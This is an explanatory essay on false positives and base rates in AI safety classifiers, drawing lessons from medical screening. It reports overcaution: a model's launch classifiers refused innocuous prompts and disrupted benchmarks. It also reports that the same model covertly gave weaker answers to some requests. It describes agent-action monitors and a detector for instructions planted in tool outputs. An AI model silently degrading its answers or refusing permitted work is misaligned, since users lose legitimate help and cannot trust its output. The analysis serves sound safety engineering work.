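Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the 2025 version, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase over a model that already refused some requests, it counted conversations rather than queries, and it came from a narrower policy. The 1.74% figure is closer in coverage, but the 2026 system with separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 1.74% came before the new architecture. A stricter limit on WildChat probably explains part of that drop, though the models and training data changed too.

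The refusal rate in production was 1.4 to 2.8 times lower than the 0.1% set on WildChat. That is a fairly good match, given that Karne's thresholds flagged 2 to 3.5 times as much when moved from WildChat to another collection of chats. The error also happened to favor users, who were refused less often than intended.

A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee high precision. At the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% and an assumed recall of 90%, 18% of refusals would be correct if one query in 10,000 were harmful, and fewer than 2% would be if one in 100,000 were. The refusal rate does limit how common harmful queries can be, because at that recall a base rate above 0.056% would push correct refusals alone above 0.05% of queries.

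### Screening in two stages

A two-stage system runs a cheap classifier on everything and a better one on whatever the first flags, much as doctors confirm a positive screening test with a second test. Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the second has 90% and 1%. If their errors are independent within each class, the million exchanges pass through like this:

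| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The second classifier alone would have a precision of 8.3%. The first stage raises the base rate in the second's input nineteenfold but lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%. *Agentic Security* (2026) expresses the same calculation in likelihood ratios, which multiply when errors are independent. Here the ratios are 19 and 90, so a flag from both stages multiplies the odds of harm by 1,710.

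The gain can disappear if the two classifiers' errors are not independent. Suppose the first classifier also flags every harmless exchange that the second one flags. All 9,990 of the second classifier's false positives then remain, and precision is 7.9%, slightly worse than without the first stage. Hard negatives increase this overlap in real systems. For example, both classifiers are likely to flag a novelist's question about poisons. The developer should therefore measure the second stage's false positive rate on harmless items that the first stage has flagged. The second stage also needs its own base-rate correction. If it was trained on balanced data, the correction in this example is −4.0 in log-odds instead of −6.9.

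Results from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that prompting the same model a second time can help separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. *Agentic Security* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. In Claude Code's auto mode, a two-stage classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, but the first answers immediately and errs towards blocking, while the second reasons before deciding, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 10,000 real actions from employees' use, the false positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two together. The share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. These figures imply that the second stage allowed about 95% of the harmless actions the first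 had flagged and still blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, a likelihood ratio of about 19. The miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

The main reason to use two stages is often cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate it as

cost per item = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

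where f is the share of harmless items that the first stage passes on. They sometimes found that two stages performed slightly better than the stronger classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. But they warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the weak first stage never faces the strong one.

The final 2026 system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, close to the 5.1% in the example. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity and needs almost no extra computing power. The second stage is a separate language model. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing power required to run the exchange classifier on all traffic.

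Unlike the example, it decides on an escalated exchange by averaging the two log-odds, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the language model. If the two classifiers erred independently, it would be right to add their evidence in full. A nearly equal average gives almost the same ranking as that sum but less extreme scores. The less extreme scores don't matter when a flag budget sets the threshold, but they would if anyone read them as probabilities.

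Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the language model's scores than two language models' scores correlated with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, and the gain in precision depends mostly on whether the classifiers make different mistakes on harmless traffic.

### Matching the response to the risk

With more than two possible responses, the operator can still choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which gives a separate threshold for each response. The losses below are invented, and one unit is the loss from switching a harmless request to a weaker model. The last column gives the threshold as a raw score for a classifier trained at a 50% base rate and used at 0.1%.

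| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Cheapest when the probability of harm is | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.12% | below 0.56 |
| Switch to a weaker model | 1 | 200 | 0.12% to 2.6% | 0.56 to 0.964 |
| Block | 5 | 50 | 2.6% to 66% | 0.964 to 0.9995 |
| Suspend the account until a person reviews it | 100 | 0 | above 66% | above 0.9995 |

A mild response lets the operator act on weaker evidence. If blocking were the mildest option, the operator should do nothing until the probability reached 0.52%, about four times the level at which switching models becomes worthwhile. Logging is even less disruptive, so its threshold can be very low. Warnings also cause little disruption. In Claude Code, a separate detector checks tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious, instead of withholding the content.

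Anthropic switches models by default when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, and it also uses switching for Opus 5 and 5.5. Users who turn switching off can edit a blocked message or send it to a weaker model themselves. If a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it only when the block comes from its biology, distillation or frontier-model-development classifiers, which had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Charging makes each false positive more expensive for the user, so it makes sense to limit charges to the most accurate classifiers.

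The threshold also depends on whether users can see the safeguard's response. Anthropic first used invisible safeguards against some requests about developing frontier models. In a statement that Simon Willison quoted, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, whereas invisible ones could be narrower and have very few false positives. It later called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible, and it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

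How a system handles repeated flags can matter as much as the threshold. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way. It stops and involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it stopped at the first block, a false positive rate of 0.4% would wrongly interrupt about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they are more common in practice because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first.

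Passing a case to a person helps only if the person reviews it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a plainly dangerous command. They blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode now refuses some actions, such as sending private data outside the company, even if the user approves.

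### Checking only risky actions or accounts

Restricting checks to situations where serious harm is possible raises the base rate without changing the classifier. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, suggest this approach for detecting impersonation on calls, where a system could check only when someone asks for money or access. They add that the right precision depends on what happens after an alarm. More false alarms can be justified when an alarm triggers a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

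Suppose 800,000 of the million exchanges are of a kind that can't cause harm, and the operator stops checking them. The base rate among the rest is 0.5%. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the classifier raises 1,990 false alarms instead of 9,990, and precision rises from 8.3% to 31%.

Exempting items from the classifier improves precision only if those items used to cause false alarms. If the classifier never flagged them, all 9,990 false alarms remain. The false positive rate on the remaining traffic is then 5%, precision is still 8.3%, and the operator has saved only computing power. The exempted actions must also be safe. Auto mode skips its classifier for reading files and for edits inside the project folder, which users can check and undo. But it ignores users' rules that allow any command to run, because those would exempt the actions most able to cause damage.

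Operators can also vary strictness by account. OpenAI vets people who defend computer systems, and its classifiers refuse fewer of their requests. This follows from the cost rule if vetted users are less likely to be malicious. If the base rate among them is a tenth of the usual rate, the same text has a tenth of the odds of being harmful, so a raw-score threshold of 0.9 should rise to 0.989.

OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious activity in the organisation's traffic exceeds set limits. Flags on one account are not independent, and such limits must allow for this. A chemist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones could collect three flags in a morning. If each flag were treated as independent and multiplied the odds of harm by 90, those three would turn a 0.1% risk into near certainty.

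## What medical screening has learned about rare conditions

HIV testing programmes also combine several positive results before acting, and they check how reliable those results are together. The World Health Organization's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024) sets the standard that at least 99% of people diagnosed with HIV should have the virus. Doctors call this share the positive predictive value, their term for precision. The standard is high because a false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary lifelong drug treatment.

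### Three reactive tests for one diagnosis

Before 2019, two consecutive reactive (positive) tests were enough for a diagnosis where more than 5% of the people tested had HIV, and three were needed elsewhere. Since 2019 WHO has recommended three everywhere, because the share of people testing positive has fallen below 5% in most services. It fell partly because most people with HIV had already been diagnosed (an estimated 86% by the end of 2022), which left fewer to find. The tests were as accurate as before, but precision under the two-test rule fell to 97–98% or lower. A safety team that bans its worst offenders can expect the precision of its flags to fall for the same reason.

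*Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* gives the minimum standard for a single test as 99% sensitivity (recall) and 98% specificity (a 2% false positive rate). Suppose 100,000 people take such a test and 1,000 of them have HIV. The test is reactive for 990 people with HIV and 1,980 without it, so only a third of the reactive results are correct. If errors are independent, a second test of the people with reactive results leaves 980 true positives and 40 false positives, or 96% precision. A third test leaves 970 true positives and about one false positive, or 99.9% precision.

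WHO cites a more detailed model with very similar results. The last column is calculated from its cost estimates.

| People tested who have HIV | False diagnoses per 100,000, two tests | Precision, two tests | False diagnoses per 100,000, three tests | Precision, three tests | Extra cost per false diagnosis avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | 0.9 | over 99.9% | $566 |
| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | 0.9 | over 99.9% | $259 |
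| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 1.0 | 99.9% | $35 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 1.0 | 99.8% | $8 |

The third test is most needed when prevalence is low, and few people have to take it then. At 1% prevalence, about 1,000 of the 100,000 do. Adding it raises the number of inconclusive results from 41 to 87 and the number of missed infections from 10 to 12. People whose first two tests are reactive and whose third is non-reactive repeat the whole sequence after 14 days.

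Using the third test as a tiebreaker doesn't work nearly as well. Some programmes give it to people whose first test was reactive and whose second was not, and diagnose HIV if it is reactive. With the error rates above and 1% prevalence, only about 20% of the people diagnosed this way would have HIV. In one study that WHO cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positives. *Performance of national HIV testing algorithms*, which covers 14 national surveys, found that a confirmatory test supported 60% of positive results in such unclear cases, though most of the unsupported results came from one survey in Uganda. A majority vote among three safety classifiers has the same weakness when harm is rare.

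Combining tests also fails if they make the same mistakes. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated combinations of rapid tests with data from six African sites. Several combinations fell short of 99% precision because the tests reacted to the same uninfected samples. One pair reached only 98.3% on samples from Conakry, Guinea. WHO therefore tells countries to measure shared false reactions before they buy tests, and to choose products that share as few as possible. A developer building a two-stage classifier can do the same by running candidate classifiers on a large set of hard negatives.

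The rest of the method is harder to apply to safety classifiers. Three independent classifiers, each with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would together reach 99.9% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, but all three would flag only 73% of harmful items. HIV programmes can require three positives because each test misses so few infections. Patients also rarely try to evade a test, whereas someone misusing an AI system will try to, and if every classifier has to agree, fooling one is enough. Requiring several positives therefore suits decisions that can wait and that do serious damage when wrong, such as closing an account, better than it suits blocking a reply.

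As a further, inexpensive precaution, a different health worker repeats the tests before treatment starts, ideally at a different site, to catch swapped samples and misread results. The equivalent for an account ban is a second reviewer who reads the original conversations without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

### False alarms over ten years

Mammography programmes accept far lower precision, because a positive result leads first to more imaging. In the United States, radiologists call back about 12% of women after a digital screening mammogram, and 4.4% of those women turn out to have cancer. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites these figures from earlier work.

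In their own study, they looked at how many women would get at least one false alarm over ten years. They used almost three million examinations of 903,495 women to estimate the chance of a first false alarm at each screening round.

| Ten years of screening | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis (3D mammography) |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 56.3% | 49.6% |
| Every two years | 38.1% | 35.7% |

When women are screened every year, a false positive rate of 8.2% per examination eventually leads to at least one false alarm for more than half of them. This risk varied with age and breast density. Among women in their forties who had yearly digital mammograms, it was 40% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 74% for those with heterogeneously dense breasts.

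European mammography programmes call back fewer women than American ones. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* puts the false-positive rate at about 2.5% per screening in Europe and 11% in the United States, but even in Europe about one woman in five has a false positive within ten screenings. For Norway, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* estimates 14,700 false positives for every 100,000 women who start screening at 50 and continue to 69.

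False alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary biopsies, and they may discourage women from later screening. They can still be informative, however. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* notes that earlier studies consistently found a higher risk of breast cancer among women in the ten years after a false-positive mammogram. A wrongly flagged account might also be somewhat riskier than average, but an operator would need to check this before treating old flags as evidence of risk.

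Counting false alarms per person is also useful for safety classifiers, which check people far more often than any medical programme does. Suppose a user sends 1,000 harmless messages a year. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.01% would give that user a 10% chance of at least one false flag that year. The chance would be 39% at a rate of 0.05% and 63% at 0.1%.

Treating false positives as independent is reasonable for mammograms. A rate of 8.2% per mammogram implies a 57% chance of at least one false positive in ten, close to the 56.3% in the study. The assumption is probably poor for chatbots, where false flags tend to cluster on users such as chemists. Fewer users are falsely flagged than the calculation suggests, but they are flagged much more often. An operator should therefore publish both the share of users with at least one false flag in a year and the number of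 false flags the worst-affected users receive.

Screening less often is a simple way to reduce false alarms in mammography. It works because a tumour missed this year will usually still be there at the next examination. Checking less often works less well for single harmful messages, because the model will already have answered any message that goes unchecked. But for a pattern of behaviour that lasts for weeks, an operator could score the account once a week instead of scoring every message, which would give the classifier more evidence each time.

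### AI and radiologists in the MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a classifier could direct radiologists' attention without adding false alarms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which included about 106,000 women. Half had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is normal in European programmes. For the other half, a commercial AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images themselves.

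*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found within two years of a negative screening. These interval cancers are the ones the screening programme is known to have missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
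| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Precision rose because radiologists found more cancers, while the number of false positives hardly changed. The work they had to do fell by 44%.

The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random assignment should give both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so unless the AI group happened to have more, many of the extra tumours must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years or never caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early tumour, which is some evidence that the extra tumours were not ones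 that would never have caused symptoms. A safety classifier can similarly raise its apparent recall by catching more borderline material that would have done no harm.

The scores determined how much attention an examination received, but radiologists still decided whom to call back. The AI system placed 1.2% of examinations in a special top category. Radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false positive, but they called back only 38.9% of them. Radiologists could also see the score while reading an examination. Knowing how likely cancer was was meant to help them raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer tumours at high ones, since people tend to overlook rare things when searching for them.

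The makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% received a 10, so there was less double reading than planned. This is a modest example of how flag rates drift from their budget when a classifier is used on new traffic.

A safety team could adopt MASAI's division of labour for its review queue, assigning one reviewer to most flags and two to those that could lead to a suspension. But the team couldn't have a person read every exchange, whereas MASAI had a person read every mammogram. Misuse that a classifier misses also may not come to light within two years.

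Randomisation may be the most useful method to borrow from medical screening. If an operator randomly assigns accounts to an old and a new classifier, both classify the same kinds of content at the same base rate, so their precision is directly comparable.

### Error rates that depend on who takes the test

The calculations for HIV tests assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same wherever the test is used, but they often vary. Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with the example of a doctor considering a new test for bacterial infections.

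In the first of two hypothetical studies, researchers tested 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 uninfected ones from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 78%. The second study tested a general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a precision of only 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore overestimate precision, even after correctly adjusting for the base rate.

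The reason is that most diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, begins at a certain level of blood sugar, and a slightly inaccurate measurement will mostly misclassify people close to that level. Clinic patients with an obvious infection and people with a bad knee are both far from the borderline for infection. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the one with many people near the cut-off, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. In the other, where the sick and the healthy were further apart, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Precision would be 81% in the first and 96% in the second, although the base rate is the same.

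Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined whether sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. They compared studies of similar tests and divided them into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a sick person tested positive were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds that a healthy person tested negative were 0.47 times as high. By the second ratio, a test with a 1% false positive rate at low prevalence would have a rate of about 2.1% at high prevalence. An earlier analysis of 23 sets of studies found a clear link with prevalence in about a third of them, mostly for specificity.

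Prevalence reflects how people came to be tested and doesn't itself cause these differences. Patients who reach a specialist and turn out to be healthy usually had symptoms that looked like the disease, which makes them hard negatives. Such people are relatively rare outside the hospital. Errors in the reference test can also produce differences that track prevalence, and Murad and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Only 14 of the 92 reviews that supplied their data had discussed the problem.

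This lesson from medicine is the one that applies most directly to safety classifiers. Combining hired testers' harmful prompts with ordinary users' harmless ones distorts a test set, just as it does a training set. The direction of the error doesn't carry over, however. In medicine, a test typically gains specificity when it moves from the hospital to the general population. For safety classifiers, developers choose the harmless test items by hand, so the false positive rate in live traffic may be lower than on the test set, if the set is full of hard negatives, or several times higher, as it was for the jailbreak detectors with thresholds set on curated instructions. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on the population that will take it, and content moderation has no obvious substitute for this either.

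### Following up only the positives

Even a study of the right population can have verification bias, the inflated recall that comes from checking only positive results. The usual example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that checking only positive results also makes specificity look too low.

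Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction in the 1980s that is still widely used. For each result of the first test, it takes the share of people with the disease among those who also had the definitive test, and assumes that the same share applies to everyone else with that result.

Suppose an operator reviews all 10,890 flagged exchanges in the million and a random 1% of the rest, which is 9,891 exchanges. The reviewers find 900 harmful exchanges among the flagged ones and one in the random sample. Counting only reviewed exchanges wrongly puts recall at 900 out of 901, or 99.9%, and the false positive rate at 9,990 out of 19,880, or 50%. The correction counts each exchange in the random sample 100 times, as when weighting a stratified sample, which lowers recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 1%.

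The corrected recall depends heavily on a single exchange. If the reviewers had found no false negatives, which would occur in more than a third of such samples, the corrected recall would be 100%. With two it would be 82%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* also found, in simulations, that the corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Samples used to evaluate safety classifiers normally contain few.

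The correction also depends on how people were chosen for the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that precision is unbiased if the decision to follow someone up depended only on the test result, but not if doctors also used other information about the patient. Operators can easily make this mistake with user reports. If reviewers looked at 100 unflagged exchanges because someone had complained about them, and ten were harmful, the correction would treat 10% of all unflagged traffic as harmful and put recall below 1%. Reported exchanges therefore have to be analyzed as a separate group. Newer methods, such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), aim for more precise estimates but still assume that recorded information accounts for who was followed up.

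When there are several tests, the correction for verification bias works on combinations of their results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to three screening tests and applies it to a prostate cancer study. An operator who runs three classifiers could likewise group exchanges by which of the three flagged them.

Safety teams can often collect data that medical researchers have to estimate. Taking biopsies from a thousand men with normal test results would be hard to justify, but reading a thousand unflagged exchanges takes a couple of days and injures nobody, although it intrudes on users' privacy. The evidence is weaker, however, because a reviewer who reads a question about toxins has to guess why someone asked it, whereas a biopsy usually settles whether a man has cancer.

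### Reading a positive result

Doctors often misjudge what a positive test result means. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The most common answer was 95%, while 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer of about 2%.

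Natural frequencies make the question easier by stating it as counts of people. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the others also test positive. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2007 that 21% of 160 gynaecologists chose the right answer, from four options, to a similar question about mammography stated in percentages. Immediately after a short training session in natural frequencies, 87% did. The effect is usually smaller. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

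This carries over to safety work with almost no change, because the difficulty lies in how people handle conditional probabilities. A review tool could show users that about one in every 12 flags like this one is harmful. The counts must come from live traffic. Reporting that the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones also uses whole numbers, but it omits the base rate, so readers will infer the 98.9% precision of a balanced test. Stating the precision outright is also better than expecting a busy reviewer to work it out.

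### Whether to screen at all

A screening programme can have an accurate test and well-informed doctors and still not be worth having. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, which Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968, lists ten criteria that public health agencies still build on. Only two concern the test itself, which should be suitable for the purpose and acceptable to the population. The disease should also be an important problem, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding cases should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and the search should be ongoing.

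Safety teams are most likely to skip the questions about follow-up. Suppose a company builds a classifier for signs that a user is planning violence, with the error rates of the running example. It produces 10,890 flags per million exchanges, of which 900 are correct. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about a year. If the company has nobody to do this and no rule about when to contact the police, the classifier protects no one and produces a list of mostly innocent people. The company should decide what it would do about a confirmed case before it chooses a threshold, and it shouldn't run the classifier if it would do nothing.

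Automatic blocking avoids part of this problem because a block needs no follow-up treatment to take effect. But its benefit still depends on how often harm would occur without it. Doctors know roughly how often an untreated tumour of a certain type becomes dangerous, but hardly anyone knows how often answering a question about a pathogen would lead to an attack. The benefit of a block therefore remains largely a matter of judgment.

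Medical screening also differs in who is harmed by mistakes. A woman considering a mammogram would herself suffer from a false alarm or a missed tumour, so she can weigh the two risks and decline. When a classifier wrongly blocks a chemistry question, the user is harmed, but a missed attack would harm other people. The user's consent therefore can't settle where the threshold for blocking should be, and users have reason to want it higher than the public does. A classifier that looks for signs of suicidal intent is closer to the medical case, because both kinds of mistake would usually harm the same person, and a flag can lead to an offer of help that they can refuse.

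## What false positives cost reviewers, users and investigators

If people check the flags before anything happens, the number of reviewers limits how many flags an operator can use. The staff needed is

reviewers = items per day × flag rate × minutes per review / (60 × hours of reviewing per day)

If the running example's million exchanges arrive every day, the classifier raises 10,890 flags a day. If each flag takes two minutes to check and each person reviews for six hours a day, checking them all takes 61 people.

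An operator with only ten reviewers can check 1,800 flags a day, so the flag rate must fall to 0.18%, however harmful a miss would be. The effect on recall depends on the classifier. The table assumes that the log-odds of harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width.

| Reviewers | Exchanges per day | Flag rate | Recall | Precision | Harmful exchanges missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
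| 61 | 1 million | 1.09% | 90% | 8.3% | 100 |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.18% | 71% | 39% | 290 |
| 10 | 2 million | 0.09% | 58% | 64% | 850 |

The 51 extra reviewers in the first row find about 190 more harmful exchanges a day, or roughly four each. Whether that is worth their salaries depends on the harm. In the third row, traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, so the threshold has to rise and the number of missed exchanges nearly triples, although nobody decided to accept more misses.

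### People who mostly see false alarms

Security analysts have worked under these conditions for decades. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the alarms they handle. Many of the alarms that practitioners called false were "benign triggers", meaning the system correctly found the behaviour it was built to detect, but there was a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. Better pattern matching won't remove these alarms, because only context separates them from attacks. The study doesn't measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

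In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% or fewer did.

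Eye-tracking studies suggest that people stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Telling them how likely a target is doesn't help much, because the effect depends on what they have recently seen. Professionals show the effect too. When researchers slipped images of known breast cancers into a clinic's ordinary work, radiologists missed more than twice as many as when they read the same images in a set with many cancers.

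The share of flagged exchanges that are harmful is the classifier's precision, so reviewers here see a prevalence of 8.3%, close to Wolfe and colleagues' 10% condition. If reviewers missed 16% of the harmful exchanges flagged, the combined recall of classifier and reviewers would be 76%, compared with 90% for the classifier alone. False positives can therefore cause misses as well as extra work. Reading a conversation differs from searching an image, so the effect could be smaller or larger. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found that people sorting emails were also worse at detecting attacks when attacks were rarer.

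Operators can raise the share of harmful cases in the queue by seeding it with known ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons into scans of real bags. Raising the share in the example's queue from 8.3% to 20% takes about 1,600 seeded cases a day, which adds 15% to the work. Reaching 50% takes about 9,100 and nearly doubles the work. Operators can also use the seeded cases to estimate each reviewer's miss rate. With 1,600 a day spread over 61 people, each reviewer would see about 130 in a working week, enough for an estimate to within about six percentage points. The seeded cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

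A cheaper option is to give reviewers a short session with many harmful cases and immediate feedback before their normal work. In experiments with airport screeners, this reduced misses for a while. Letting people correct a hasty answer helped in some simple tasks but not in harder ones. Large differences in reward between right and wrong answers removed the prevalence effect in one experiment, though an employer might hesitate to pay moderators that way.

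### Deciding what people should see

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests using a language model to filter queues that consist mostly of harmless content, such as noisy user reports, before human reviewers see them. The filter needs high recall so that it passes on most of the violations, and a false positive rate low enough to remove much of the harmless content.

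A filter that keeps 95% of the correct flags in the example and discards 80% of the wrong ones would leave 2,853 flags, 30% of them harmful, and cut the number of reviewers needed from 61 to 16. It would also discard 45 harmful exchanges. But if the higher share of harmful flags lowered the reviewers' miss rate from 16% to 10%, they would catch about 770 harmful exchanges, compared with 756 without the filter.

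A filter can also select cases by how likely the model is to be wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict errors in a language model's moderation verdicts, so that verdicts that were likely to be wrong could be escalated to a person. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible verdicts and the language model's stated confidence. The language model can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive, which sends the item to a senior reviewer, or that the policy doesn't settle the case, which shows the policy team where a rule needs work.

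On OpenAI's moderation data, with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the method escalated 148 of about 900 items, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence measure. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the expected cost by 71%, from $132 to $38. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, costs fell for some language models but hardly changed for others.

The 71% overstates the saving, because the cost formula leaves out the errors that reviewers catch and then subtracts their cost again. The published scores imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test. The actual reviews and the remaining errors would together cost roughly $120, far below the simple measure's total of about $210 but only slightly less than the $127 it would cost to trust the model every time.

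Review saves so little here because the researchers set its cost at 64% of the cost of an error, and they estimated the cost of an error from lost customers. At that rate, checking a verdict saves money only if the verdict is more likely wrong than right. Preventing a missed threat would justify many more checks, but the formula assigns a missed threat the same cost as a wrongly removed joke. Errors also made up about a sixth of the test items, so the escalation rates are a poor guide to a system that looks for one harmful item in 1,000.

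### False flags per user

Small error rates add up for people who are checked often, as they do with yearly mammograms. Anthropic reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries for its latest weapons classifiers. At that rate per exchange, someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent.

False positives cluster among certain users, though. Suppose 95% of users have a false positive rate of 0.01%, and the other 5%, who work in fields such as chemistry or network security, have a rate of 0.81%. The average is still 0.05%. After 1,000 exchanges each, only 14% of all users have had at least one false flag, but those in the second group have had about eight each on average.

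### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to be cautious, and warned at launch that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and incorrect flags. That figure can't be compared directly with a rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 100 queries, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect about 5% of sessions. If each had ten, the rate per query would have to be about 0.5% to affect the same share.

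Complaints began within a day. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) described customers whose harmless questions the model had refused. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Researchers reacted most angrily to the safeguards on requests about developing frontier models, which were invisible at first. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some of these requests, and that Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The low rate offered little reassurance, because a researcher who can't tell which answers the system weakened has reason to doubt all of them. A visible false positive does less damage than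 a hidden one because the user loses only one answer.

The classifiers also disrupted research on the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, a loss of about 40% of its correct answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. That is three times the launch figure for ordinary sessions, which contain far fewer hard negatives than test questions in science and security.

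### Why Anthropic set the threshold so low

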